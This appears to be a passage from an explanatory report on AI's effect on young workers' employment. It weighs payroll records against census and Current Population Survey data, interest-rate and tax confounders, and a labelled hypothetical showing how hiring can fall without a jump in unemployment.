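The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so higher borrowing costs are a plausible cause of the early decline. The two studies differ on how much these costs contributed.

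Frank and colleagues found no significant extra effect of AI exposure on unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release when they allowed the link between exposure and risk to vary with the Federal Reserve's policy rate. Without this adjustment, the extra effect looked large and highly significant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Their estimate for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI barely changed in the sample that starts in 2018, from −0.179 to −0.178, and shrank from −0.193 to −0.174 in the sample that starts in 2021. Highly exposed occupations also tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI.

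Frank and colleagues check whether exposed jobs suffered when interest rates were high. Because rates rose in the same period that AI tools spread, their adjustment could attribute damage to interest rates that had another cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead check whether exposed jobs are the kind that rising rates have hurt before. Their control relies on rate changes from before 2020, which mainly affected goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software or finance.

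The later data support Brynjolfsson and colleagues on one point. The payroll gap kept widening until mid-2026, even after interest rates stopped rising and then fell. High rates may well have helped start the decline, but they are a less convincing explanation for why it lasted so long.

A tax change in 2022 is another possible cause. Before then, American companies could deduct software development costs, including developers' salaries, in the year they spent the money. From 2022 they had to spread the deduction over five years, which made developers more expensive in the short run. Frank and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis. The tax change cannot explain much of the payroll gap, because the estimate is still −0.190 without computer occupations and −0.166 without technology firms.

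### Payroll records and the census survey

The payroll gap is much harder to detect in national survey data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their payroll records with the American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024, the latest years available. In the payroll records, young people's employment grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. In the survey, it grew 2.2 points less, with a confidence interval from −5.5 to +1.1, which includes zero.

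The payroll sample covers only full-time employees, but that explains little of its disagreement with the survey. Limiting the survey to similar workers changes its estimate to −1.9 points. The next table uses this narrower group and shows that the disagreement varies greatly by industry.

| Industry group | Share of young workers: payroll | Share of young workers: survey | Gap: payroll | Gap: survey |
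|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | 34% | 22% | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Goods-producing | 23% | 20% | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | 18% | 21% | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 16% | 24% | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | 10% | 14% | −8.0 | −1.5 |

The payroll data and the survey agree closely in professional services, information and finance, so a large gap in those industries is unlikely to be specific to companies that use ADP. But these industries, where the gap is widest, make up a third of young workers in the payroll sample and only about a fifth in the survey, so the payroll figures give them too much weight.

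The largest disagreement is in education, health and public administration. According to the survey, young people's employment there grew by about 13% in the most exposed jobs and fell by 12% in the least exposed. AI can presumably do as much of a receptionist's work in a hospital as in a law firm, so if the survey is right, what happens to exposed jobs depends heavily on how much the industry is growing or how readily its employers adopt AI.

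The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which altered the weights that turn the survey's 2024 answers into national totals. The bureau advises users to compare percentages and averages across years where possible, rather than totals, but the gap is based on totals. Counting respondents without weights changes the overall survey estimate from −2.2 to −4.7 points and cuts the positive figure for education, health and public administration from 24.5 to 11.2. These changes narrow the disagreement but leave most of it.

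Some young people may also have found AI-exposed jobs at companies outside the payroll sample. The sample has few very small firms, and Americans have been applying to start businesses in much larger numbers than before the pandemic. If a bank in the sample hires fewer analysts and a start-up outside it hires more, the payroll records show only the drop in hiring at the bank. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against assuming that the gap they found is the same size across the whole economy.

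### Graduate unemployment in summer 2026

In a September 2026 study, Fairlie and Wu asked whether recent graduates were having more trouble finding work. They used the Current Population Survey, which records both education and employment, and defined recent graduates as people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree is a bachelor's and who are no longer enrolled in school.

The study focuses on June, July and August, when each new class enters the job market. Fairlie and Wu thought 2026 might be the first summer when enough companies were using AI for its effects on graduates to show up.

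| Summer | Unemployment rate of recent graduates |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 7.8% |
| 2026 | 7.3% |

TechSpot reported that the rate for 2026 was within the range of the previous four summers. It was a point higher than in 2022, the last summer before ChatGPT, but half a point lower than in 2024. Whether graduates' prospects seem to be getting worse or better therefore depends on the starting year.

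To allow for changes in the wider economy, Fairlie and Wu compared recent graduates with college graduates aged 30 to 49 and with young people who have no degree. For example, if unemployment rises by 1.0 percentage points among recent graduates and 0.4 among older ones, the extra rise for recent graduates is 0.6 points. They found no statistically significant extra rise compared with either group. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching did not change that conclusion.

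Either an AI effect or a problem shared by all new graduates would raise recent graduates' unemployment relative to the other groups, so these comparisons should detect either one. The result is evidence against any large new shock to graduates in 2026, whatever its source.

Comparing the survey's results between summers gives weaker evidence against a moderate or gradual effect of AI. If the survey reached 2,000 recent graduates each summer, the margin of error on the change between two summers would be about 1.6 points, so a one-point increase would not be statistically significant. If AI had been reducing junior hiring since 2023 or 2024, the earlier summers would already include some of the decline, and comparing 2026 with them would miss that part.

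Fairlie and Wu also checked whether unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations with more AI exposure or more remote work. They found some evidence of a link with remote work. But first-time job seekers have no previous occupation, so this comparison is of little use for understanding the newest graduates.

### How hiring can fall without a jump in unemployment

The payroll study counts people in particular jobs, while Fairlie and Wu count people without any job, so the two sets of results can differ without contradicting each other. The made-up example below follows 100 young graduates as employers cut back on exposed jobs.

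| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Working in AI-exposed jobs | 70 | 62 |
| Working in other jobs | 23 | 28 |
| Looking for work | 7 | 8 |
| Studying or not looking | 0 | 2 |
| Unemployment rate | 7.0% | 8.2% |

Employment in exposed jobs falls by 11%, as in the payroll records. Of the eight graduates who miss out on these jobs, five take other work, two go back to college or stop looking, and one becomes unemployed. The unemployment rate rises by 1.2 points, too little to detect in a survey with a margin of error of 1.6 points.

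The five who found other work may still be worse off. Any who trained as analysts and now work in restaurants count as underemployed. But underemployment among recent graduates was higher in 2017 than in spring 2026, so there is little sign that graduates have moved into such jobs in large numbers. Others may have found graduate jobs less exposed to AI, such as teaching or nursing, and lost little.

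Fairlie and Wu leave out anyone enrolled in school, so they don't count graduates who start a master's degree because they couldn't find a job. Even their broader measure, which includes people who want a job but are not searching, excludes these graduates.

*AI and Young-adult Jobs*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group (EIG), criticizes arguments that AI is replacing young graduates for relying only on the unemployment rate, which counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work. The same criticism applies to using a steady unemployment rate to argue that AI has had no effect. SIEPR notes that AI could be disrupting parts of the job market without much effect on national figures, and reports that human resources executives see its impact mainly in companies merging roles and avoiding hiring.

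Graduates who settle for other work can also affect the comparison with people who have no degree. If a graduate who would have become an analyst takes a job in a shop, someone without a degree may miss out on that job, so unemployment rises among non-graduates instead. Comparing the two groups would then understate the damage, because part of it would have moved to the benchmark group.
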